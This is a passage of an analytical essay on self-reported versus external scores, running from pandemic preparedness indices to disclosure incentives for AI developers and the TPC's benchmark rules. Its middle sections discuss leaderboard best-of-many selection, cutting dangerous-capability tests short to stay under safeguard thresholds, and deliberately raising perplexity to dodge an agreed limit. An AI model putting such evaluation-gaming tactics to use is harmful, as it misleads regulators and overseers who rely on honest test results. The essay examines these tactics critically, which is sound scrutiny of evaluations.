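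A correlation can't show how much stricter they were. If every government rated itself exactly 20 points above the experts' score, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, therefore measured the gap directly. They took 108 cases, from 93 countries, in which a country had completed both assessments in the same calendar year, and compared 1,445 pairs of matching scores. On average, the governments' own scores were 13 points higher. The gap shrank as WHO revised the forms:

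| Period | JEEs compared | Matching indicators | Average gap (SPAR minus JEE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to 2020 | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| July 2022 to 2023 | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

(Only three countries completed both assessments between these last two periods, because of the pandemic.)

A gap of 20 points equals one level on the five-level scale. A 6-point gap would result if governments rated themselves one level higher than the experts did on three in ten indicators and agreed with them on the rest.

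The improvement is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. The questionnaire that countries filled in at the start didn't use the five levels, so part of the original gap came from comparing two kinds of scale. The periods also cover mostly different countries, since at most 15 of the 93 countries can appear more than once in the 108 assessments.

Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, emphasise that 25 of the 28 indicators in the latest period showed no statistically significant difference. With only 22 countries, the test is weak. If the differences on one indicator had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have to reach about 9 points to be significant, so the test would usually miss a true gap of 6. The average can also be near zero when the scores for individual countries differ widely in both directions.

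Self-ratings may be higher even when officials are not trying to look good, because they may count a capacity as present when a plan or laboratory exists, while the visitors ask for evidence that it works. The gap was widest for countries with middling scores, where the level descriptions leave more room for judgement. Scores near the extremes leave less room for a gap, because two scores that average close to 100 must both be close to 100.

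The experts' score depends on who is on the team, so it isn't the true value either. Two teams might score the same country differently, as two laboratories do when they test the same thing. A country normally gets one team per evaluation, so we can't tell from these data how much scores vary between teams.

### Regional use of the scores

WHO's regional offices use the evaluations mainly to help governments plan. The regional emergency director for the Western Pacific co-led the mission to Papua New Guinea, whose government will use the findings to write a costed national action plan. Donors can then direct their money to the gaps. Planning this way doesn't require comparing Papua New Guinea with other countries, and Haider and colleagues point out that WHO never designed the JEE for such comparisons.

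PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, asks governments to submit the annual self-assessment by 28 February. Countries in the region have also used the SPAR form as the basis for voluntary external evaluations. Using one form for both purposes avoids matching two sets of indicators, and it might be a better arrangement than the JEE. But it leaves the region with few JEE scores to compare with those from other regions. Only two of the 108 pairs came from the Americas, and the 95% confidence interval for the region's average gap runs from −7 to +34 points.

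The other regional averages also need care, because the mix of earlier and later forms differs by region. The gap was 23 points in South-East Asia and 8 in Europe, but 70% of the South-East Asian pairs came from the earliest forms, when gaps were large everywhere, compared with 33% of the European ones. The difference may therefore not mean that South-East Asian governments rated themselves more generously. Europe's gap also grew in the latest editions, contrary to the general trend.

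Self-ratings can't replace missing JEE scores in a regional comparison. Suppose ten countries are equally well prepared, and experts would give each of them 50. If five have had a JEE and the other five have only a self-rating that is 13 points higher, the regional average is 56.5, and the countries that never invited the experts appear to be the best prepared. Subtracting 13 points from each self-rating would correct the average but not the individual scores, because the gap differs between countries, indicators and editions. Bishowkarma and colleagues would like a common score that also draws on exercises and reviews of real emergencies, but describe it as future work.

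### The first COVID-19 results

The GHS Index came out in late 2019, just before the pandemic. It ranked the United States first in the world, with 83.5 points, and the United Kingdom second.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly rich OECD countries by averaging their ranks for coronavirus cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The rank correlation with the index was −0.41, meaning that countries with better index scores tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, which scored only 54 on the index, came first.

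The data on recoveries were poor. New Zealand had a recorded recovery rate of 124%, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom had one of 0.45%, presumably because its records were incomplete. Norway was in the middle of the table on cases, deaths and tests but 35th on recoveries, which lowered its overall rank to 26th. The poor data make the ranking less reliable, but they do not vindicate the index, since the United Kingdom also ranked 28th on cases and 33rd on deaths.

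Haider and colleagues first tested the GHS Index and the JEE against how quickly 26 countries had detected a case imported from China. The number of infected travellers likely to arrive explained most of the differences in speed, and preparedness scores added very little. The researchers then compared the scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was +0.31 for the GHS Index and +0.37 for the JEE, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

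Much of this was due to age. In Haider and colleagues' model, each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with 10% more deaths, so a country with ten points more would have about 2.6 times as many (1.1¹⁰). Once the model included age, neither score significantly predicted more or fewer deaths.

The date of the comparison also affected the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and death rates was +0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, as one would hope. The results of a study that stopped in spring 2020 partly reflected which countries the virus had reached first.

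### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Countries with good laboratories and records count more of their deaths. This can make well-prepared countries look worse, because official figures in countries with weak testing may miss the great majority of deaths. Researchers therefore turned to excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre. To adjust for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

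mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × people of that age)

The ratio's denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had at American death rates. If two countries each had 20,000 excess deaths, but the younger would have had 10,000 at American rates and the older 40,000, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The older country did much better for its age structure, although both had the same number of excess deaths.

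Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was +0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so the index accounted for about 15% of the variation between countries (0.39²). The association remained when Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income, and each 5-point increase in the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower.

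However, the result depends heavily on who estimated the deaths. When the team used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead of IHME's, the relation disappeared. Ledesma and colleagues explain that those two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which are least complete in poorly prepared countries. That is a reasonable argument for IHME's figures, but IHME also has to model deaths where records are missing. The age adjustment magnifies errors in countries with young populations. If a model overestimates deaths by 5,000, the ratio rises by 0.5 for the younger country in the example but by only 0.125 for the older one. Many low-scoring countries have young populations and poor records, so the finding depends most on the least certain data.

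Some of the researchers also had an interest in the result, since the GHS Index project reports that NTI, one of the index's makers, took part in the study. To their credit, they published the estimates that were unfavourable to the index.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues had already adjusted for age and under-reporting, also using IHME's data, in 177 countries up to September 2021. They found no meaningful association between COVID-19 outcomes and 12 measures of preparedness, including the JEE and the GHS Index. So the adjustments alone don't explain why Ledesma and colleagues got a better result.

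Unlike the other team, Bollyky and colleagues tested infection rates and the share of infected people who died as separate outcomes, and they adjusted for more background conditions. If good preparation reduced both outcomes by 15%, deaths would fall by 28% (1 − 0.85²), but each 15% effect would be harder to detect than the combined one. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, though neither study can confirm it.

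Trust was more clearly related to infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer infections, assuming trust was the cause. Ledesma and colleagues found something similar within the GHS Index. The category with the strongest correlation (−0.59) was "risk environment", which covers matters such as government effectiveness and public confidence. It was also the only category whose correlation held when other estimates of deaths were used. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States ranked 30th in this category and had the 41st lowest mortality ratio.

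### Which criticisms hold

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that the early studies were no reason to reject the scores.

Their objection to official death counts is sound. A 2024 follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found no relation between the GHS Index and reported cases 100 days after a country's first case. In estimates that included unreported infections, a 10% higher index score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate. The objection about age is also sound when a comparison includes both very young and very old populations. But adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of the countries that Madden (2026) selected for *Covid-19 related excess mortality*.

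Stoto and colleagues also object that these studies compare countries at a fixed point and reduce a long, varied crisis to one total. This is fair, but it applies equally to the favourable studies. Richer countries with effective governments have more laboratories and better plans, and they differ from other countries in many more ways. Ledesma and colleagues analysed each part of the index separately, so their results can't show whether the laboratories or the government that paid for them saved lives.

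I find their last defence harder to accept in full.

SPAR and the JEE were meant to identify gaps in capacities that are necessary but not sufficient for good outcomes, not to predict the outcomes themselves. Defenders of preparedness scores say this of such scores in general, but the claim is less convincing for the GHS Index, which ranks countries and labels some of them "most prepared". And if a capacity is necessary, countries that have it should do better on average, even if some waste it through bad leadership.

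The index may also work badly for some kinds of country. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries, but not to any meaningful degree in islands. Some islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, an option the index hardly measures.

### Agreement is not prediction

The GHS Index and the JEE had a correlation of 0.82 in Haider and colleagues' data, although neither predicted deaths. They agreed partly because the index uses some information from the JEE. Even two separate teams could agree closely if both counted plans and laboratories but overlooked whether people would follow public health advice.

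Poor agreement between two instruments limits how well either can predict an outcome. If both measure the same thing with independent errors, the correlation between them estimates their reliability, and neither can be expected to correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of that correlation. The limit is about 0.71 for the SPAR and JEE items that agreed least, which had a correlation of 0.51, and about 0.91 for a correlation of 0.82. Better agreement raises the limit, but the correlation with deaths can still be zero.

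The narrowing gap between SPAR and JEE scores is therefore an encouraging sign that governments report honestly and consistently. It is not evidence that either score predicts how well a country will cope with the next pandemic, which Bishowkarma and colleagues treat as a separate question.

How well the scores predict outcomes may also depend on the type of emergency. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of 2010 to 2016 in which 10% higher scores were associated with 14% to 20% fewer outbreaks and similar events that crossed borders. A score could indicate how well a country contains ordinary outbreaks but be a poor guide to how it handles a pandemic that reaches every country.

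### Revisions since the pandemic

In 2021 WHO expanded SPAR from 24 indicators to 35, and in 2022 it published a third edition of the JEE. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* explains that two review bodies had asked for changes in light of COVID-19. The new edition pays more attention to vulnerable groups. According to MEDBOX's *Joint External Evaluation Tool*, it also separates financing from legislation and merges emergency planning with emergency operations centres. Bishowkarma and colleagues say a more gradual scoring scheme brought the two tools closer together.

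The GHS Index went from 34 indicators in 2019 to 37 in 2021. The United States kept first place, but its score fell from 83.5 to 75.9. Since the questions had changed, the lower score doesn't by itself mean the country had become less prepared.

WHO's tools now also include simulation exercises and reviews during and after real emergencies, which are ways to observe performance instead of rating capacity. These come closer to what the pandemic tested, although one country's exercise may be much easier than another's.

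WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* reports that amendments to the Regulations came into force in September 2025. A new committee of member states will oversee how countries carry them out, but its powers are still in dispute. *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties’ Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026) argues that the draft terms of reference would weaken governments' role in that oversight.

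By August 2026, experts had completed 196 JEE missions in 130 countries, so 66 were repeat visits. Many of these repeat countries probably had their first visit under an older edition of the tool, so their two scores will differ partly because the tool changed. If experts scored some repeat visits under both editions, WHO could work out how much of the change in score came from changes in the country's preparedness.

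## What competitors choose to disclose

Every government has to report under the International Health Regulations, however poor its score. AI developers mostly choose which results to publish, and their rivals read what they publish. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s. They first concluded, optimistically, that under certain conditions almost every seller will publish even mediocre results without being required to.

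### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose many laboratories each know the quality of their own model, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A laboratory can publish its true value or stay silent, but it can't lie, because anyone can verify what it publishes. Customers pay according to the quality they expect.

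If every laboratory stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average quality, 0.5. A laboratory with a quality of 0.8 would be underrated, so it publishes, and so does every other laboratory above 0.5. Customers then expect only 0.25 from those that are still silent, so every laboratory above 0.25 publishes and the expectation falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst laboratory has nothing to gain by publishing.

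Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops part of the way down if disclosure has a cost, for example because it informs rivals. Let the cost be c, in the same units as quality, and suppose that laboratories below some value t stay silent. Customers expect t/2 from them. A laboratory exactly at t does equally well by publishing, which is worth t − c, and by staying silent, which is worth t/2:

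t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If publishing costs 0.2, the 40% of laboratories with a quality below 0.4 stay silent. Readers expect a silent laboratory to have a quality of 0.2, so a laboratory with a quality of 0.39 would gain only 0.19 by publishing, which is less than the cost. If the cost is above 0.5, nobody publishes. Under these assumptions, silent laboratories still have lower quality on average than those that publish, but a silent laboratory may have a respectable model.

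Ronald Dye added another obstacle in 1985: customers may not know whether a seller has any results. Suppose publishing is free but only three in four laboratories have run the test. Laboratories with poor results can then hide among those with no result, whose quality averages 0.5. The same kind of calculation puts the cut-off at one third, so every laboratory with a result below that withholds it.

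### When customers can't compare the results

Customers often can't judge quality from a published AI test result, although these models assume they can. Suppose a share s of customers can interpret the result, and the rest regard every AI system as average whatever its maker publishes. Publishing then improves a laboratory's standing only with the first group, but the cost, c, is unchanged. The cut-off becomes 2c/s. If c is 0.2 and s is 0.5, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and 80% of laboratories stay silent.

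A shared metric that everyone understood would bring the share of laboratories that stay silent back to 40%, as long as the cost of disclosure didn't change. But rivals can understand a comparable figure too, and if the new metric doubled that cost to 0.4, 80% of laboratories would still stay silent. This extension of Verrecchia's example is only an illustration, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI companies. It does suggest that making results easier to compare could give some developers a new reason to withhold them.

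When results aren't comparable, laboratories can also publish many of them without revealing much about how their models compare. If laboratory A's model leads on five of ten benchmarks and laboratory B's leads on the other five, each can publish an accurate table showing only the five on which its own model leads. A sceptical customer would guess that the laboratories had chosen favourable benchmarks, but couldn't tell from either table that the two models are level.

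### Do people treat silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory test of voluntary disclosure. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, only a first player who saw a 1 should stay silent.

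The players reported high numbers, but they withheld low ones more often than the theory predicts. When the guessers heard nothing, they weren't sceptical enough and on average guessed too high. The silent players had mostly expected this. If guessers guess 2 when they hear nothing, a player with a 1 gains a point by staying silent. Repeated feedback on the true numbers made the guessers more sceptical.

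Buyers of AI models seldom get feedback of that kind, and may never learn a test result that a company doesn't publish. It is therefore plausible that they stay too trusting, although the experiment involved simple numbers and small payments rather than companies choosing software.

*To Review or Not to Review?*, by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012), found similar evidence in films that studios hadn't shown to critics before release. Moviegoers should have taken the withholding as a warning, but these films earned 10% to 30% more than the researchers' model predicted from their other features, and audiences tended to be disappointed afterwards. The studios chose which films to withhold, so some other difference between the films may explain part of the result.

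The best-known evidence on how disclosure affects quality comes from restaurants, but it has not held up well. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Scores also rose where restaurants could choose whether to display their grades, as one would expect if customers distrusted restaurants that didn't display one.

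In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. When the team analysed other southern counties as if they had introduced grades at the same time, they found the same "effect" there.

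The re-analysis undermines the claim about health. Restaurants may still have responded to the grades, but rising scores are weaker evidence of this than falling illness would be, because scores also rise when inspectors become more lenient. Published AI scores have a similar weakness, since a developer that reports better numbers each year may be building better models or getting better at the tests people look at.

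### Twenty-seven versions of one model

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and developers have often advertised their models' rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model before release and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

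Choosing the best of many ratings raises the published figure even if the versions are equally good. If the ratings of 27 identical models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above the average. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to the site, their ratings differed by 17 points.

Some companies also got much more data from the site, which they could use to train models for it. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from the site's questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the 112% relative gain the paper headlines.

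LMArena, the organisation behind the site, rejected much of this. It replied that:

- its policy on private testing was public, and any developer could use it
- a company that submits fewer versions hasn't suffered unfair treatment
- publishing ratings for models that nobody can use makes no sense
- the 112% came from ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, and not from votes on the site.

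The last objection is correct, so the 112% figure is weak evidence of how many rating points a company could gain on the site. The first two objections answer a charge of favouritism but not the problem of selection. If every developer may publish the best of as many attempts as it likes, the ratings partly reflect who made the most attempts. Many of the researchers also had a stake in the argument, since they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

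Luck of this kind fades as a released model collects new votes, but a version tuned to please voters keeps its advantage, and it may not be the version that customers get. In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and tightened the rules.

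The private versions and the two Maverick rankings are documented, but the increase in each company's public rating from the selection is an estimate. It depends on how much the private versions differed from one another.

### Which scores open a launch page

As well as making choices about private tests, a company decides which benchmarks to mention first when it launches a model. The opening of OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The ARC-AGI-3 figure is the Provider Adapter result; the score from the Standard harness was 62.7%.

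OpenAI's reason for presenting its scores in this order is not known. A marketing department would prefer to lead with 99.9%, but so would an engineer who believes that customers will use the model with its memory intact. All three scores are at or near the maximum, which makes them an impressive opening but leaves little room to show whether a rival's model is better.

A single launch page isn't enough to establish a pattern of selective disclosure. A proper study would list every benchmark a developer reported for one model, check which were missing from its next launch, and run the new model on those. If the new model did worse on the missing benchmarks than on the ones the developer kept, that would be good evidence of selective disclosure. The study would have to allow for benchmarks that developers drop for good reasons, as OpenAI did with two faulty coding benchmarks.

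### Partners want one thing and competitors another

American states that report on their preparedness and companies that report on their AI models both grade themselves, but their incentives differ. A state may gain by reporting a gap because it helps justify a grant, although the money didn't reliably go to the capabilities with low ratings. The state also has little reason to hide the gap from neighbouring states, which may be the ones that send help.

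Developers want customers to see high capability and regulators and the public to see low risk. Anything else they reveal may help a rival. For most capabilities, these motives encourage developers to test hard, because a better harness or a bigger budget raises the score they can advertise.

For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, developers have a motive to report low scores. Suppose a developer will add expensive safeguards if its model scores 50% on a test. The model scores 40% with a budget of 10 million tokens and gains 5 points each time the budget doubles. A developer that stops at 20 million tokens reports 45% and releases the model without the safeguards. At 40 million, the model would have scored 50%. The reported 45% is accurate, and anyone who repeats the test with the same budget will confirm it.

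This also breaks the condition on which unravelling depends. A high score proves that a model can do something, unless the model cheated or the answers leaked, but a low score proves inability only if the tester tried hard enough. For dangerous capabilities, a low score is the good result, and outsiders find that kind of result hardest to verify.

It is easy to go from this argument to the claim that developers deliberately test too little. What people have observed is more limited:

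- None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues audited in 2025 described elicitation in full.
- In the UK institute's cyber tests, small token budgets hid a good deal of ability.
- OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra's cyber capabilities before the evidence was conclusive. A company that wanted only to look safe would have waited.

None of this shows whether any developer has cut a test short to avoid a threshold. The motive to do so also differs between subjects. Customers pay for a model that finds flaws in software, and the launch page that reports Astra's 100% on ExploitBench also lists cybersecurity among the model's strengths. Hardly anyone will pay for a model that helps with nerve agents. If developers do cut tests short, they are more likely to do so in biology and chemistry than in hacking.

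An outsider could check whether a developer tests dangerous capabilities less thoroughly than the ones it advertises by repeating its tests with the same access and a larger budget. If the outsider got much higher scores on the dangerous capabilities but similar scores on the advertised ones, the difference would be hard to explain by chance or general carelessness.

### OpenAI gives away a trade secret

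In November 2026, OpenAI chose to publish the log-perplexity of its base models, a type of figure that Hindustan Times describes as a closely guarded trade secret. OpenAI admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", which is a cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's terms, but it considered shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this.

Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that publishing also keeps OpenAI in the news and makes it the reference point that competitors have to follow. Both motives are the outlet's speculation, but they are plausible. A company that chooses the industry's metric gets one it already knows how to measure and improve.

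The timing can also be interpreted in more than one way. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the figures began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI had published at the end of 2025, the latest model on the graph would have looked little better than GPT-4. By November 2026 it had good results to report, which companies have more reason to disclose. Free Press Journal mentions a footnote in which OpenAI describes the improvement in 2026 as steep and attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, an explanation that would please investors.

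A sudden acceleration would also worry a company about safety, so the timing fits the stated motive as well as it fits a promotional one. OpenAI also published the flat years, which it could have left out if the graph were purely promotional.

OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by publishing the figure. It used its own private code as the test text, and most rivals can't run their models on it. They learned that OpenAI's figure had fallen from about 0.91 to 0.76, which tells them something about its pace, but they couldn't work out exactly how far ahead or behind they were. Using private text made the figure hard to compare, but it also limited what OpenAI revealed. OpenAI didn't commit itself to anything either, since Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

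OpenAI's behaviour after a disappointing model would be better evidence of its motives. If the company keeps publishing the figure even when it stops improving or a rival's is better, selective disclosure becomes a much less convincing explanation.

### Microsoft follows

Microsoft answered almost immediately with its own figure for MAI-2 Base. Suleyman, its AI chief, also committed the company to sharing its pretraining progress. Pretraining is the stage that produces a base model.

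Microsoft is an unusual competitor to OpenAI because it owns a stake in the company that may be worth more than $100 billion, sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and uses them in its own products. It has also spent the past year or so trying to depend less on OpenAI. This information comes from *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Business Insider report.

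According to the same article, Microsoft had a reason to want the comparison. At a staff meeting in October, Suleyman said the company's new base model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. He based this on confidential comparisons, which Microsoft could make because it had technical information about OpenAI's models. In public in November, he said only that the two models were close. He may have been more careful in front of outsiders, or the October comparisons may have used different text.

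The theory of unravelling would predict much of this. Once OpenAI had published, a company that had recently caught up had more to gain than lose by showing it. Microsoft could also reply more easily than anyone else, because it already had the test text and the same tokenizer. Its reply is therefore weaker evidence that ordinary rivals would disclose than it first appears.

### Anthropic and Google

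Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have published its own figures by 30 November, when Zvi called on them and other laboratories to do so. Google doesn't appear to have given a reason, and PYMNTS doesn't present the objection from Google DeepMind's researchers as the company's answer to OpenAI.

According to Zvi, Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not named a particular metric. The preference may be sincere, since perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining, but it would also suit a company that didn't want to disclose its perplexity score.

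Zvi suggests a legal explanation, though Anthropic did not give this reason itself. Anthropic had recently gone public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which securities law restricts what a company can safely announce. If it published an important figure now, investors might ask why it had left the figure out of the document it filed before the sale of shares. Microsoft is also publicly traded and did publish, but it had not recently gone public.

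Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that METR saw equivalent figures when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, though he says he has no private information. If he is right, Anthropic was willing to share figures with an evaluator that it withholds from its rivals. That would be consistent with Verrecchia's model, because disclosure does much less competitive harm when the reviewer keeps the figures confidential.

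OpenAI's release of its own figures suggests that it expected the benefits to exceed the cost. Zvi's post also infers from the release that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive, but this doesn't follow, because another company may face a higher cost or have a worse number. In the earlier example, only laboratories above 0.4 publish, although all face the same cost of 0.2.

Anthropic may also have a reason to dislike log-perplexity per token as a unit. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more pieces than OpenAI's does, which lowers the log-perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, at 0.31 bits per byte, but the first company's tokens average 4.2 bytes and the second's 3.36. Their log-perplexities would be about 0.90 and 0.72 nats per token.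 If the limit were 0.70, the second company would appear to have almost reached it.

Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki wasn't making a specific proposal and that correcting for tokenizers isn't hard. Manheim accepts that a correction is possible, but argues that a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

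Companies want low perplexity when it is a sign of quality, but if an agreed limit meant that they had to stop at a low figure, a company close to the limit would want a higher one. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. A company could, for instance, let its model get worse at predicting kinds of text that appear in the test but that few customers need. Manheim thinks a base model's perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other metrics, but he agrees that a developer determined to spoil its own score on a known dataset could do so without much trouble.

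## Rules that make competitors report on common terms

If companies can inflate or spoil their own scores, a shared metric also needs rules for running the test and someone to enforce them. Database and computer vendors came to this conclusion and set up the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988. It is probably the best example of competitors agreeing on a metric and then policing one another.

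### The tests that vendors rewrote

In the 1980s, businesses began to record cash withdrawals and sales in central databases as they happened, and vendors competed over whose system could process the most transactions per second. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is an insider's account of the tests they used. One of these, IBM's TP1, simulated cash machines but left out the network and the time that customers spend at the keyboard. These omissions made systems look faster than they were, and nobody supervised the test.

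In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, and a system had to complete 95% of transactions in under a second. The number of users and the size of the database had to grow with the speed a vendor claimed. Vendors also had to publish the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance.

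The better test didn't help, because vendors often dropped the requirements that lowered their scores. Some vendors were frustrated too, since their rivals' claims were ruining everyone's credibility. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC.

The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, came out in November 1989. It was largely DebitCredit with a looser time limit and stricter checks that the system handled data reliably. The important addition was a full disclosure report for every result. Under the TPC's current rules, the report and its supporting files must be detailed enough for another member to recreate the result. Rivals may also copy the tuning and application code in the report for their own TPC tests, but not protected parts of the product. A company that finds a clever way to run the test must therefore share it to publish the score.

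### Price per unit of performance

The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second, at a cost of $25,500 per transaction per second. The highest ever was 3,692, at $4,873 each. Multiplying speed by unit cost gives total costs of about $0.84 million and $18 million. The fastest system was more than 110 times as fast as the first but cost about 21 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only about fivefold.

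An AI score reported without the cost of the run can mislead readers in the same way, because a larger budget may account for some of a model's lead. ARC Prize published the costs of its Astra runs, so readers can check for this.

Even the price-adjusted improvement overstates what customers gained. Shanley attributes some of the rise in scores to better hardware and software, and some to unoptimised early tests and to vendors learning from each other how to run the benchmark.

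### Challenges, auditors and a ban on special features

Vendors began complaining about each other's benchmark results as soon as the first were published. During 1990 and 1991, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) turned its Technical Advisory Board into a body that investigates such complaints. The board makes a recommendation, the full council votes on it, and a result with a serious violation is removed from the official list. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* gave members 60 days to challenge a result on a later benchmark, TPC-D. A vendor can't avoid a review by withdrawing its result.

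Competitors make good checkers in this system because they understand the technology and lose sales if a rival exaggerates, although they may also gain from a ruling against that rival.

In 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not cover such options. The council never decided who was right, but it banned "benchmark specials", features or prices designed mainly to improve test results without helping real users. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

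The council also made independent audits compulsory before publication. According to Tech Monitor, it had previously only recommended them, and vendors had to bear the extra cost. Auditors have a conflict of interest when the vendors they check are paying them, but the council decides who may audit. Candidates normally sit an exam and serve an apprenticeship. The council can revoke their certification, so an auditor who favours one client could lose the right to work for any of them.

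A major violation of the advertising rules carries a fine of only $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 if the company has had another in the past four years. Companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars or more running the tests, so they probably worry more about losing a result or about a press release describing the violation.

### Where the TPC failed

The ban on special features was not enough to keep TPC-D useful. The council introduced this benchmark in 1994 to represent people asking a large business database questions that nobody had prepared for. *TPC Benchmark Status March, 1999* (Shanley, 1999) reports that the time needed for several of the benchmark's queries had fallen nearly to zero. New database software could calculate partial answers while loading the data, before anyone had asked a question.

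Advance calculation is useful to a company that runs the same reports every month, so it was not a benchmark special. But it meant that TPC-D no longer measured what its name suggested. Nambiar and Poess write in *The Making of TPC-DS* that the council had decided TPC-D was "effectively broken". The council split it into two benchmarks, TPC-R for predictable reports and TPC-H for unexpected questions, and restricted advance calculation in TPC-H. TPC-R attracted little interest, and the council dropped it in 2006. Engineers could still tune their systems for TPC-H because they knew its short list of queries.

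The council also has little power over companies that stay outside its process. In June 2020 Nvidia claimed that its systems had beaten the record on a TPC data-analysis test by factors of 19.5 and 37. According to Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021), Nvidia had rewritten the queries in another language. The head of the TPC committee for that test believed Nvidia had also timed only one of the test's three parts. The council called the comparisons invalid. Nvidia denied wrongdoing, said the changes allowed the test to run on its graphics chips, and promised to submit official results. Its chips may well have been much faster, but nobody could tell from those figures by how much.

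Vendors could prevent the publication of independent tests. After the researcher David DeWitt published an unflattering study of Oracle's database in the 1980s, Oracle added a licence term forbidding people to publish benchmarks of its systems. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) reports that most database vendors eventually adopted similar terms.

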